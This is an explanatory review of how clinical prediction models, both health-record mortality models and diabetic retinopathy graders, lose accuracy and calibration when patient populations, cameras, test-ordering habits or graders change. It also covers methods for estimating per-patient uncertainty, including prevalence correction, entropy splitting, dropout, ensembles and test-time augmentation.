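# Uncertainty and confidence in health-record models and diabetic retinopathy screening when the patient population changes

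## What the models predict and what their confidence means

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's recorded data to estimate a probability, such as the probability that the patient will die during this hospital stay or already has an eye disease. Some models use electronic health records, while others use photographs of the retina to look for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the back of the eye. Both kinds learn from data on past patients. When a new site applies them to different kinds of patients, with different cameras or care routines, the probabilities may be less reliable.

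### From a hospital record to a risk

An electronic health record is a hospital's running file on each patient. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the intensive-care records of one Boston hospital. These include age and sex, vital signs that nurses check about once an hour, laboratory results, drugs, procedures such as dialysis, free-text notes, imaging reports, billing codes and dates of death. An average admission has 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements. A blood test appears in the record only if someone ordered it, so the data reflect the hospital's practices as well as the patient's condition.

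The simplest way to calculate risk from a health record is with a weighted sum. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes APACHE IV, a standard intensive-care score that uses measurements from the first 24 hours, other illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis. APACHE IV multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score z, and converts z into a probability of death with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

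Neural networks use far more of the patient's record. *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records* (Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that turns every drug, laboratory value and word in the notes into a short list of numbers, which are adjusted during training. The network pools these lists into one-day blocks and passes the blocks in order through a recurrent layer, which carries a summary forward from one day to the next. Two further layers combine the last summary with the patient's age and sex to produce one probability of death. To predict diagnoses at discharge, the same design has one output per diagnosis group. A model for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, can also use this design with a different label, but it has to run repeatedly during the stay because it is meant to give early warning.

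### From a photograph to a grade

Diabetic retinopathy begins when high blood sugar weakens the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels bulge and leak. Later some close, and the starved tissue grows fragile new vessels that bleed and can pull the retina loose. *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Conquer, Lambolais and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a third of people with diabetes have the disease and about a tenth have a form that threatens their sight. Early disease often causes no symptoms, so screening programmes photograph people who still see well. A photograph takes a minute or two per eye, often without drops to widen the pupil, and a specialist elsewhere can read it later.

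Graders place each photograph on the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, which condenses the 14 levels of an older research scale into five.

| Grade | Name | What the photograph shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No abnormality |
| 1 | Mild | Only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels |
| 2 | Moderate | More than microaneurysms, less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe | Widespread bleeding within the retina, beaded veins or abnormal small vessels |
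| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye |

The most important boundary in screening is between grades 1 and 2. International guidelines recommend referring patients at grade 2 or worse to an eye specialist, as Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. These grades together make up referable retinopathy, which Band and colleagues label "sight-threatening". *Association between uric acid and referable diabetic retinopathy* counts only grade 3 and above, so two papers can report on "referable" disease and mean different patients. Macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, can occur at any grade and needs a separate judgement.

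Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, follow the usual steps for automated grading. They shrink each photograph to 384 × 384 pixels and feed it to a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The network reduces the pixels to a list of features, and a final layer turns the features into five scores, one per grade. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives five positive numbers that sum to 1. If these are 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.05 for grades 0 to 4, the model's grade is 2, and its probability of referable disease (grade 2 or higher) is 0.55 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.80.

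Nothing in the softmax guarantees that the 0.80 matches a real frequency. Hasan and colleagues, like many others, weight their training so that rare grades count for more. Only 154 of their 2,930 training photographs show severe disease and 1,434 show none, so an error on a severe photograph counts about nine times as much as an error on one showing no disease. This keeps severe disease from having too little influence on training, but it also shifts the five numbers towards the rare grades, regardless of how common those grades are in the clinic.

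### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the AUC in terms of pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without. It is the share of all such pairs in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted probability. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% probability should have the outcome.

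Ten intensive-care patients are enough to pull the two apart. Two of them die.

Model A gives the two patients who die a risk of 90% each and the eight survivors 60% each. Pairing each patient who dies with each survivor makes 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, and A ranks all of them correctly, so its AUC is 1. But its risks add up to 6.6 expected deaths, and only two patients die. Model B gives everyone 20%. Two in ten die, so B is perfectly calibrated, but every pair is a tie. Ties count as half, so its AUC is 0.5, and it can't help a ward decide whom to watch. Model C gives 0% to five of the survivors and 40% to the other five patients, including the two who die. It is calibrated, its AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81, and a ward could use its risks without adjusting them. Relabelling A's outputs could fix its calibration, but relabelling can't help B rank patients because B gives them all the same risk.

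Two models can rank patients almost equally well but differ in calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two British models of ten-year heart risk on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated risk. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

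The most common single number for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into B bins, for instance 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Bin b holds n_b of the N predictions. Their average is conf(b), and acc(b) is the fraction of those cases in which the predicted outcome occurred. For model A, the eight patients at 60% contribute 0.8 × 0.6 and the two at 90% contribute 0.2 × 0.1, for an ECE of 0.50. Models B and C both have an ECE of 0, which is one reason to always read ECE alongside AUC.

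Some papers compute expected calibration error (ECE) by binning the predicted probability of the outcome, while others bin the model's confidence, meaning the probability it attaches to its own answer, so that a 3% risk of death becomes 97% confidence in survival. Binning by confidence can hide errors. Suppose a model gives half the patients a 10% risk and 20% of them have the outcome, and it gives the other half a 90% risk and all of them have it. Every risk is ten points too low. But the model's confidence is 90% for every patient, and its answers are right for 80% of the first half and 100% of the second, so the errors cancel and the ECE is 0. ECE also depends on how the bins are drawn and does not show whether risks are too high or too low. For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues treat a plot of predicted against observed frequency as the main tool.

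### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Ten copies of a network that differ only in the random numbers that start their training can reach an average prediction of 50% in two ways. All ten may return about 50% for one patient, while five return 10% and five return 90% for another.

The record of the patient at a steady 50% does not contain enough information to determine the outcome. This is data uncertainty, often called aleatoric uncertainty. More training patients would not remove it, though a further test on this patient might. The split result reflects model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, because several models fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for this patient. More training patients of this kind would bring the copies' predictions closer together. Dusenberry and colleagues model the outcome as a coin flip with probability λ. Data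 uncertainty is the randomness of the flip, and model uncertainty is a spread over λ itself. The two cannot be told apart from the mean of the copies' predictions alone, because the formulas that separate them require the individual predictions.

Retinal grading has a lot of data uncertainty because the disease worsens gradually but the scale divides it into steps. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Bragança, Caliari and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbouring grades can look alike and that experts disagree about them. The referral decision depends on one of these subtle boundaries, the one between mild and moderate disease.

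Model uncertainty is the part that should grow when the patient population changes, because the training data did not constrain the copies' predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Theory does not guarantee this increase, since ten copies trained on data from the same hospital can all make the same mistake.

### How the new patients can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. A model is trained to estimate p(y|x), the probability of the outcome y given the inputs x.

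Under covariate shift, the inputs change but p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the new hospital may have older patients or order different laboratory tests, or the clinic may use a different camera. If a model had learned p(y|x) exactly for every possible input, its probabilities would still be correct. Real models learn it only where they have data, so a network trained on sharp photographs may get blurred ones wrong.

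Under prevalence shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with it look the same as before, and so do patients without it. For example, a specialist eye clinic sees more retinopathy than a general screening van, but a grade 3 retina looks the same in both. A model can still rank patients by risk as well as before, even though its probabilities are all too low or all too high. If the new prevalence is known, one can calculate how far off they are.

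The link between inputs and outcome can also change for reasons that prevalence does not explain, which many papers call concept shift. For example, a better treatment may save patients whose measurements would once have predicted death, or graders at a new clinic may set the boundary between mild and moderate disease slightly differently. This is the hardest kind of shift to detect because the inputs may look the same as before. Detecting it requires new outcomes, because no measure of uncertainty based on the inputs alone can reveal it.

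All of these occur together at real sites. In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries developed at 18 European and American centres, where 31% of patients had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. If only prevalence had differed, the model's predicted risks in Innsbruck would have been too low. They were instead too high and too extreme, so something else must also have differed.

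### The datasets that recur

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public collections.

| Dataset | Origin | Size | Share with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | One Boston hospital, 2001–2012 | 38,597 adults, 53,423 intensive-care stays | 11.5% die in hospital |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | 139,367 patients, 200,859 stays | – |
| EyePACS | United States | 88,702 photographs | 19–20% referable |
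| APTOS 2019 | India | 3,662 public photographs | 40.6% referable |
| IDRiD | India | 516 photographs | 63% referable |
| DDR | China, 147 hospitals | 12,522 gradable photographs | 45% referable |
| Messidor-2 | France | 1,744 gradable photographs | 26.2% referable |

*VR-FuseNet* (2025) provides the grade counts used to calculate the share for DDR, and *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) provides those for IDRiD. Referable disease is more than three times as common in IDRiD as in EyePACS. Even moving a model from APTOS to IDRiD, which are both Indian datasets, changes both the camera and the mix of grades.

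The labels differ too. One clinician graded each EyePACS photograph, and *An interpretable multiple-instance approach for the detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* cites an estimate that a quarter of the photographs are too poor to grade. For Messidor-2, a panel of three experts agreed on each grade. Some of a model's apparent errors in France may therefore be differences in grading. Many of the uncertainty experiments on hospital records use MIMIC-III, which is old and has a larger successor, MIMIC-IV.

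### Does confidence fall where accuracy falls?

Models are expected to be less accurate on new patients than on patients like those they were trained on, so safety depends on whether their confidence drops along with their accuracy. If it does, a clinic can send the doubtful cases to a clinician, and the drawback is mainly the extra time this takes. Otherwise, wrong predictions go through with the same confidence as correct ones. Band and colleagues judge an uncertainty estimate by how well it tracks whether the prediction is correct.

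Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026), in *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, used APTOS to train small classifiers for referable retinopathy on top of three pretrained image networks. On APTOS, all three had AUCs between 0.980 and 0.985, and their ECEs after a correction were 0.014 to 0.022. On Messidor-2, with the same correction, the AUCs fell to 0.915, 0.745 and 0.697, and the ECEs rose to between 0.086 and 0.149. The APTOS results gave almost no indication of which network would perform well on Messidor-2.

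At a new site, a model's average confidence may be far too high while its least confident cases are still the ones most often wrong. Referring those cases to a clinician would then work, though the model's probabilities would be misleading. Alternatively, average confidence may match accuracy while the individual scores carry no information about which patients the model has got wrong. ECE measures only the average match between confidence and accuracy, so an experiment on referral also needs to check whether less confident cases are wrong more often.

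## Describing how the new population differs

A hospital that wants to use an existing model can start by listing how its patients differ from the training data and working out how each difference should change the probabilities. The remedy depends on the cause. If the only difference is that a disease is rarer, adjusting the model's output probabilities for the new prevalence is enough. A new camera usually requires changes to the images or the model. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for prevalence when the camera is the cause can badly damage calibration.

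*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that models that infer a cause from its effects respond to a different mix of patients in the opposite way to models that predict an effect from its causes. Retinopathy causes the marks in a photograph, so a grading model is the first kind. For this model, the change is a prevalence shift, so the AUC stays the same but calibration gets worse. A model that predicts future heart attacks from age and cholesterol is the second kind. Here the change is a covariate shift, so calibration holds if the model has learned the risks well, but the AUC changes because the patients have become easier or harder to tell apart.

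The evidence for this is suggestive. Across 1,170 external tests of 342 heart-disease models, van Amsterdam found that the variance of the change in AUC was about eight times larger for models that predict future events than for models that detect present disease. However, only 16 of those tests involved present disease, and the data included no calibration figures. Many health-record models also use both causes and effects of a condition as inputs. A sepsis model, for example, may use age, which raises the risk of infection, and fever, which infection causes.

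### Changes in hospital records

Differences in which tests doctors order are easy to overlook. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor ordered the test was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders predicted survival better than the results did. A model trained on such data learns from doctors' suspicions of illness as well as from test results. At a hospital that runs the same tests on everyone at admission, the model's risk estimates for healthy patients will tend to be too high.

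Test-ordering habits can also change within one hospital. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that predicts death within two weeks, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) and D-dimer tests (for blood clots) fell, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease dropped by 0.12. But the team detected no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test for heart damage.

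In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues arranged 181 measurements by hour for the intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III and found more than 90% of the entries missing. They filled each gap with the last known value and added a marker for whether anyone had taken the measurement, so the model's inputs also reflect charting habits. Sicker patients have fewer gaps in their records. In *Hidden in plain sight* (2014), Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues report that surgical patients with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. A site that tests a model only on patients with fairly complete records is therefore testing it on its sicker patients, and will overestimate how common the outcome is.

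Coding rules affect both inputs and outcomes. When US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, the number of codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, grouped the codes in MIMIC-IV into broad chapters to reduce the effect of the change. The data still formed two clusters, one from before the switch and one from after, and the switch was associated with worse mortality predictions. Billing codes can also distort the outcome when they are used as the label. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin, an expensive fluid treatment. Patients who receive it are more likely to get a sepsis code, while patients on cheaper fluids get one only in the most severe cases. A model that predicts the sepsis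 code is therefore predicting different things at hospitals with different billing habits.

When treatment improves, patients with the same measurements face a lower risk. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a COVID-19 mortality model trained before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the risk of death afterwards.

A change in case mix should do less harm to a model that predicts death, provided that the model's inputs capture what has changed, but they often don't. In Toronto, models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals failed at academic ones, and the AUC for patients aged 65 or older fell by 0.05. Subasri and colleagues suspect that this is partly because nursing-home admissions are more common at the community hospitals. Some causes are not recorded at all.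 *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* points out that the eICU database has no data on patient load, budgets or the wealth of the local population, all of which may affect care.

All of these things change gradually over the years, and occasionally they change abruptly. In 2008 the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-III replaced its record software, and the item number for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. The public dataset hides the calendar year, so Nestor and colleagues obtained special access to it, trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. The AUC for predicting death fell by as much as 0.29 after the switch. When they grouped the raw items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both numbers counted as heart rate, the drop shrank to 0.06. Most of the drop therefore came from changes in how the data were labelled, which a site can catch before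 launch by checking that every input arrives under the expected name and in the expected unit.

### Changes in retinal photographs

*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a grading network trained on the Indian APTOS photographs and tested on the French Messidor-2 collection. Its sensitivity, the share of referable cases it caught, fell from 92.7% to 35.0%, and its AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795. The Messidor-2 photographs come from one camera model, while the APTOS photographs come from many clinics, in 17 sizes, and are less sharp after resizing.

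The software that processes photographs between the camera and the network also affects accuracy. When Boumeshed and colleagues left out a contrast-enhancing step for the French photographs only, as an earlier version of their pipeline had done, sensitivity fell further, to 21.9%. Swapping the red and blue channels cut agreement with the human grades from 0.455 to 0.074 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. No formula predicts the direction of such errors. In this case the network erred towards finding no disease, which it reported in 86.4% of the French photographs when the true figure was 58.3%.

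Field of view affects what a label means. Most screening cameras capture 45 degrees of the retina, but EyePACS clinics take three overlapping views of each eye. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) explain in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* that the EyePACS graders gave one grade to the whole eye, and that the researchers then attached this grade to each photograph of that eye. Some photographs are therefore labelled with a grade for damage outside the frame. A model trained on these labels may overstate the risk at a clinic that takes and grades a single central view.

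Pupil dilation affects a screening model mostly through image quality. A small pupil lets in less light, so a clinic that doesn't use dilating drops can expect more dark or shadowed photographs. Ethnicity matters because the colour of the retinal background varies with pigmentation. The size of either effect is hard to establish from the usual datasets because they differ in several ways at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists scanner, prevalence and population as all changing between EyePACS and APTOS or Messidor.

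The mix of disease can differ even among referable patients. By the grade counts in Boumeshed and colleagues, 20% of referable photographs in APTOS show proliferative disease, against 8% in the French dataset, Messidor-2. Moderate disease is usually harder to spot than proliferative disease, so a model may miss more cases in Messidor-2 for that reason alone. The difference also means that this is not a pure prevalence shift, which would require referable patients to look the same at both sites.

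### When different people grade the photographs

Changing the graders changes the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Earlier studies that Krause and colleagues cite found kappas of only 0.40 to 0.65 between graders. For their own study, three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, the individual specialists had caught 74.4% to 82.1% of the referable cases, with very few false alarms. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1%. Of the 25 referable photographs that the majority vote missed, 22 had been graded as showing no disease.

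These gaps are large enough to be mistaken for a change in prevalence. By consensus, 210 of the 1,813 photographs (11.6%) showed referable disease. The specialist with the lowest sensitivity would have reported it in about 9.2% of the same photographs.

The team also compared the consensus with a majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and examined all 193 disagreements. Missed microaneurysms explained 36% of them. Image artefacts explained another 20%, and many of these were dust spots or lens marks that recur across photographs, so a new camera can change the labels as well as the images. A further 16% were over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. If nothing else is visible, that distinction separates mild from moderate disease and so determines whether the patient is referred.

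APTOS also has inconsistent labels. Boumeshed and colleagues found 221 pairs of near-identical photographs in its training set, and in 52 of those pairs the two copies had different grades. Their experiment can't show how much of the model's apparent failure in France comes from differences in grading.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A pure prevalence shift has an exact solution. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) starts from Bayes' rule, written once for each population. Let π be the prevalence and x the patient's data. Dividing the probability of disease by the probability of no disease gives the odds, and the overall frequency of x cancels:

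$$\frac{p(\text{disease}\mid x)}{p(\text{no disease}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{disease})}{p(x\mid \text{no disease})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

By definition, a prevalence shift leaves the first fraction on the right as it was and changes only π. Dividing the equation for the new site by the equation for the old one leaves

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

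Band and colleagues give the share of referable disease in EyePACS as 19.6%. If a model trained on EyePACS is used at a site with the 40.6% found in APTOS, the prevalence odds rise from 0.196/0.804 = 0.244 to 0.406/0.594 = 0.684, a ratio of 2.80. A photograph scored at 0.20 has odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 2.80 gives odds of 0.70, so at the new site the same photograph should have a probability of 0.70/1.70, or about 0.41.

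Suppose a model detects a current infection from vital signs, and 7% of patients have the infection at the old hospital and 2% at the new one. The prevalence odds fall from 0.0753 to 0.0204, a ratio of 0.271. A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.429. Multiplying these by the ratio gives odds of 0.116, or a corrected probability of about 0.10. A ward that responds to every score above 0.25 would respond to patients whose real risk can be as low as 8%.

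The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same positive number, so it does not change their ranking. The move to the new site does not change the AUC either, because the AUC compares the scores of patients who have the disease with the scores of those who don't, and having more patients in one group does not change how either group scores. Van Amsterdam's proof also covers sensitivity and specificity at any fixed cut-off.

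*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 30 medical imaging tasks, resampling the test images so that only the class proportions changed. Calibration error grew as the proportions moved away from those in the development data. Temperature scaling, a popular fix that divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, could not correct this error, because a prevalence shift adds a constant to every score on the log-odds scale and division only rescales the scores. A correction that included such a constant and used the new prevalences kept the error close to zero, even when those prevalences were slightly wrong. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

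The "old prevalence" in the formula has to be the prevalence the model effectively learned, which can differ from the raw prevalence in the training data. Boumeshed and colleagues weighted their training so that all five grades counted equally. Three of the five grades are referable, so the effective prevalence was about 60%, although only 41% of the training photographs were referable. Subasri and colleagues balanced deaths and survivors, so their effective prevalence was about 50%. Using the raw prevalence for either model would give the wrong multiplier.

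### When the correction makes things worse

Suppose the outcome is death within the month, and its rate fell from 7% to 2% because the new hospital admits younger patients. If the model already uses age, a patient with a score of 0.30 still has a 30% risk. The correction would lower the estimate to 10%, making staff more likely to overlook a patient who needs attention.

When retinal screening moves to a new population, the photographs usually change as well as the prevalence of disease. Referable disease is rarer in Messidor-2 (26.2%) than in APTOS, so the formula lowers every probability. But the probabilities from Boumeshed and colleagues' network were already far too low in Messidor-2, so the correction would have increased the error. The cut-off that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity was 0.187 in APTOS and 0.007 in Messidor-2, whereas a change in prevalence alone would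 not have moved it.

Estimating the new prevalence from the model's outputs can lead to the same error. One common method averages the outputs, uses the average as the new prevalence, corrects the outputs, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) tests this method on a model that looks for dividing cells in tissue slides from a new scanner. The scanner had shifted the outputs, and the method treated that shift as a change in prevalence and amplified it. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of detections that are correct, fell from 0.725 without the correction to 0.552 with it.

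### Telling the cases apart

Some types of shift can be distinguished without labels. Roschewitz and colleagues compare old and new images by the model's outputs, which respond to prevalence, and by features from a separate network trained without labels, which respond to things like the camera. They then estimate the new prevalence, resample the old images to match it, and compare again. If the features no longer differ, prevalence explains the shift; otherwise, the inputs have changed as well. Averaged over several kinds of medical image, the method identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time with 500 new images and 95% with 1,000. On retinal images it recognised every mixture of the two shifts with 1,000 images, but the team had created those mixtures by blending whole datasets from three countries, which is an easy case. Like any method that works without labels, it cannot detect a change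 of graders.

A small random sample with local labels helps a great deal. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that detecting a change in prevalence takes fewer labels than detecting a change in the link between inputs and outcome. With 200 photographs and a true prevalence of 40.6%, the prevalence estimate is accurate to within about seven percentage points, which puts the corrected score in the EyePACS example between 0.34 and 0.48. This range is rough, but much more accurate than 0.20.

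The same 200 photographs can show whether the correction is valid. About 81 of them will be referable. A model that used to catch 92.7% of such cases should catch about 75 if only prevalence has changed, and would catch about 28 if it failed as badly as the APTOS model did in France. A five-point fall in sensitivity would be too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Comparing the model's scores between the two sites, separately for diseased and healthy patients, also helps, because a change in prevalence alone leaves both distributions the same.

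| What the local labels show | Likely cause | Prevalence correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity and AUC as before, but all risks too high or all too low | Prevalence | Apply it |
| Risks match outcomes, AUC has moved | Case mix, in a model of future events | Leave the risks alone |
| Risks wrong, ranking about as good as before, sensitivity or specificity has moved | Inputs, treatment or labels | Not enough; recalibrate with local data |
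| AUC well down and risks wrong | Camera, software, tests ordered or labels | Not enough; repair the inputs or retrain |

Labels appear in two rows because outcomes collected at the new site don't show whether the model is worse or the graders are stricter. The direct check is to send the new graders a batch of photographs from the old site, mixed in with their own, and see whether they give the same grades as the old graders. For hospital records, a clinician can read a few dozen charts and count how often the billing code matches what happened to the patient.

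## Computing an uncertainty estimate for each patient

A clinic needs an uncertainty estimate for each patient because a prevalence correction can't show which individual predictions are unreliable. The estimate should be high for doubtful cases and low for safe ones. The methods that need the least computation calculate it from the probability the model already gives. Others measure how much several predictions for the same patient differ, or how far the patient's data are from the training data.

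### The probability and its entropy

The simplest score is 1 minus the highest class probability. A photograph whose likeliest grade has a probability of 0.55 scores 0.45. Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5. For yes-or-no outcomes, the two scores rank patients identically because both depend only on how far p is from 0.5.

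With five grades, the rankings can differ, and entropy over the grades can differ from entropy over the referral decision. If a model splits its probability for a photograph evenly between grades 3 and 4, the entropy is 1 bit over the grades but zero over the referral decision, since both grades lead to referral. A screening programme should therefore add up the probabilities of the referable grades first and use the total to compute the entropy of the referral decision.

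Any error in the probability carries over to both scores. In the earlier example, the prevalence correction raised a photograph's probability from 0.20 to 0.41. This also raises its entropy from 0.72 to 0.98 bits, so the correction has to be made before the scores are computed. Entropy also peaks at a probability of 50%, while many hospital decisions depend on a different threshold. On a ward that treats patients whose risk is above 25%, the decision is least clear for patients near 25%.

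These scores require no extra computation and no access to the model's weights. But a single network gives only one probability per patient, and Band and colleagues point out that this can reflect data uncertainty but not model uncertainty.

### Splitting the entropy in two

If several equally well-fitting models give predictions p₁ to p_M for the same patient, with average p̄, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

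$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy is the average of the models' own entropies and measures data uncertainty. The mutual information is the remainder and measures model uncertainty. It is how much uncertainty about the outcome would fall, on average, if one learned which model was right.

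Suppose five copies of a network give these predictions for two patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.48, 0.52, 0.50, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.50 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy | 0.999 bits | 0.502 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.001 bits | 0.498 bits |

For patient 2, the five entropies are 0.286, 0.286, 0.469, 0.469 and 1 bit, which average 0.502 bits. Subtracting this from the total of 1 bit leaves 0.498 bits. So about half of patient 2's uncertainty comes from disagreement between the copies, compared with almost none of patient 1's.

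Mutual information is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. If five copies give a patient risks of 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 10%, the highest is ten times the lowest, yet the mutual information is only 0.02 bits. A ward that acts on risks of 5% or more would act on two of these predictions and ignore the other three. For health records, the range of predictions or the share of copies at or above the ward's threshold is often more useful. With only a few copies, the calculated total entropy and mutual information are also slightly too low on average.

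Band and colleagues use total uncertainty to decide which patients to send to a clinician, because a prediction can be wrong for either reason. Separating the two components is more useful for deciding whether to collect more training data or order a further test.

### Getting several predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but it stays on in Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016. The network processes the same photograph repeatedly, with different units switched off each time, and the outputs serve as the separate predictions. Band and colleagues used five runs per photograph. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which compared uncertainty methods on more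 than 242,000 retinal photographs, used 50.

Monte Carlo dropout needs no retraining if the network already has dropout layers, but someone must be able to switch them on when the model makes predictions. The spread of those predictions also depends on the dropout rate, which the developers choose, so the same spread can indicate different amounts of uncertainty in different models.

A deep ensemble consists of copies of a network trained separately from different random starts, as in the two-patient example. Dusenberry and colleagues searched for the best settings for their hospital-record network, then trained copies of it with those settings. An ensemble of five needs about five times as much storage as one network, and about five times as much computation to train and run. Running it is usually the smaller problem. Band and colleagues report that a graphics card with a little over 6 GB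 of memory can run the models in their benchmark. Screening results can also take a few seconds per photograph, whereas an early-warning model may have to update its predictions for every patient on a ward throughout the day.

A variational Bayesian network replaces each weight with a bell curve that has its own mean and width. Training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\bigl[\log p(y\mid X,w)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr]$$

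where w stands for the weights, q for the learned bell curves and p(w) for the curves chosen before training. The first term penalises a poor fit to the training outcomes y given the inputs X. The second penalises moving away from the starting curves. Weights that strongly affect the fit end up with narrow curves, and weights that the data barely constrain stay wide. To make a prediction, one draws a value for every weight, runs the network and repeats.

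This takes one training run instead of five, but it roughly doubles the number of values to learn. In Band and colleagues' benchmark, the standard version needed larger machines than the other methods, and memory limits allowed only one draw of the weights per training step. Less demanding versions use fewer random numbers. The rank-1 version multiplies each weight table by two random lists, so a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. Dusenberry and colleagues tried bell curves on different parts of their network. They found that using them only for the lists of numbers that represent drugs, laboratory values and words captured model uncertainty more efficiently than an ensemble. In principle, a drug that few training patients received should keep wide curves, which would widen the spread for the next patient who takes it.

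### Repeated runs that leave the weights alone

Test-time augmentation runs the same model on slightly altered versions of a photograph, such as flipped, cropped or brightened copies. Jebeli and colleagues used 20 versions per photograph, averaged the predictions and took their standard deviation as the uncertainty. The method works even with a commercial product that returns only a probability. If a small change in brightness moves the probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the prediction depends on something other than disease.

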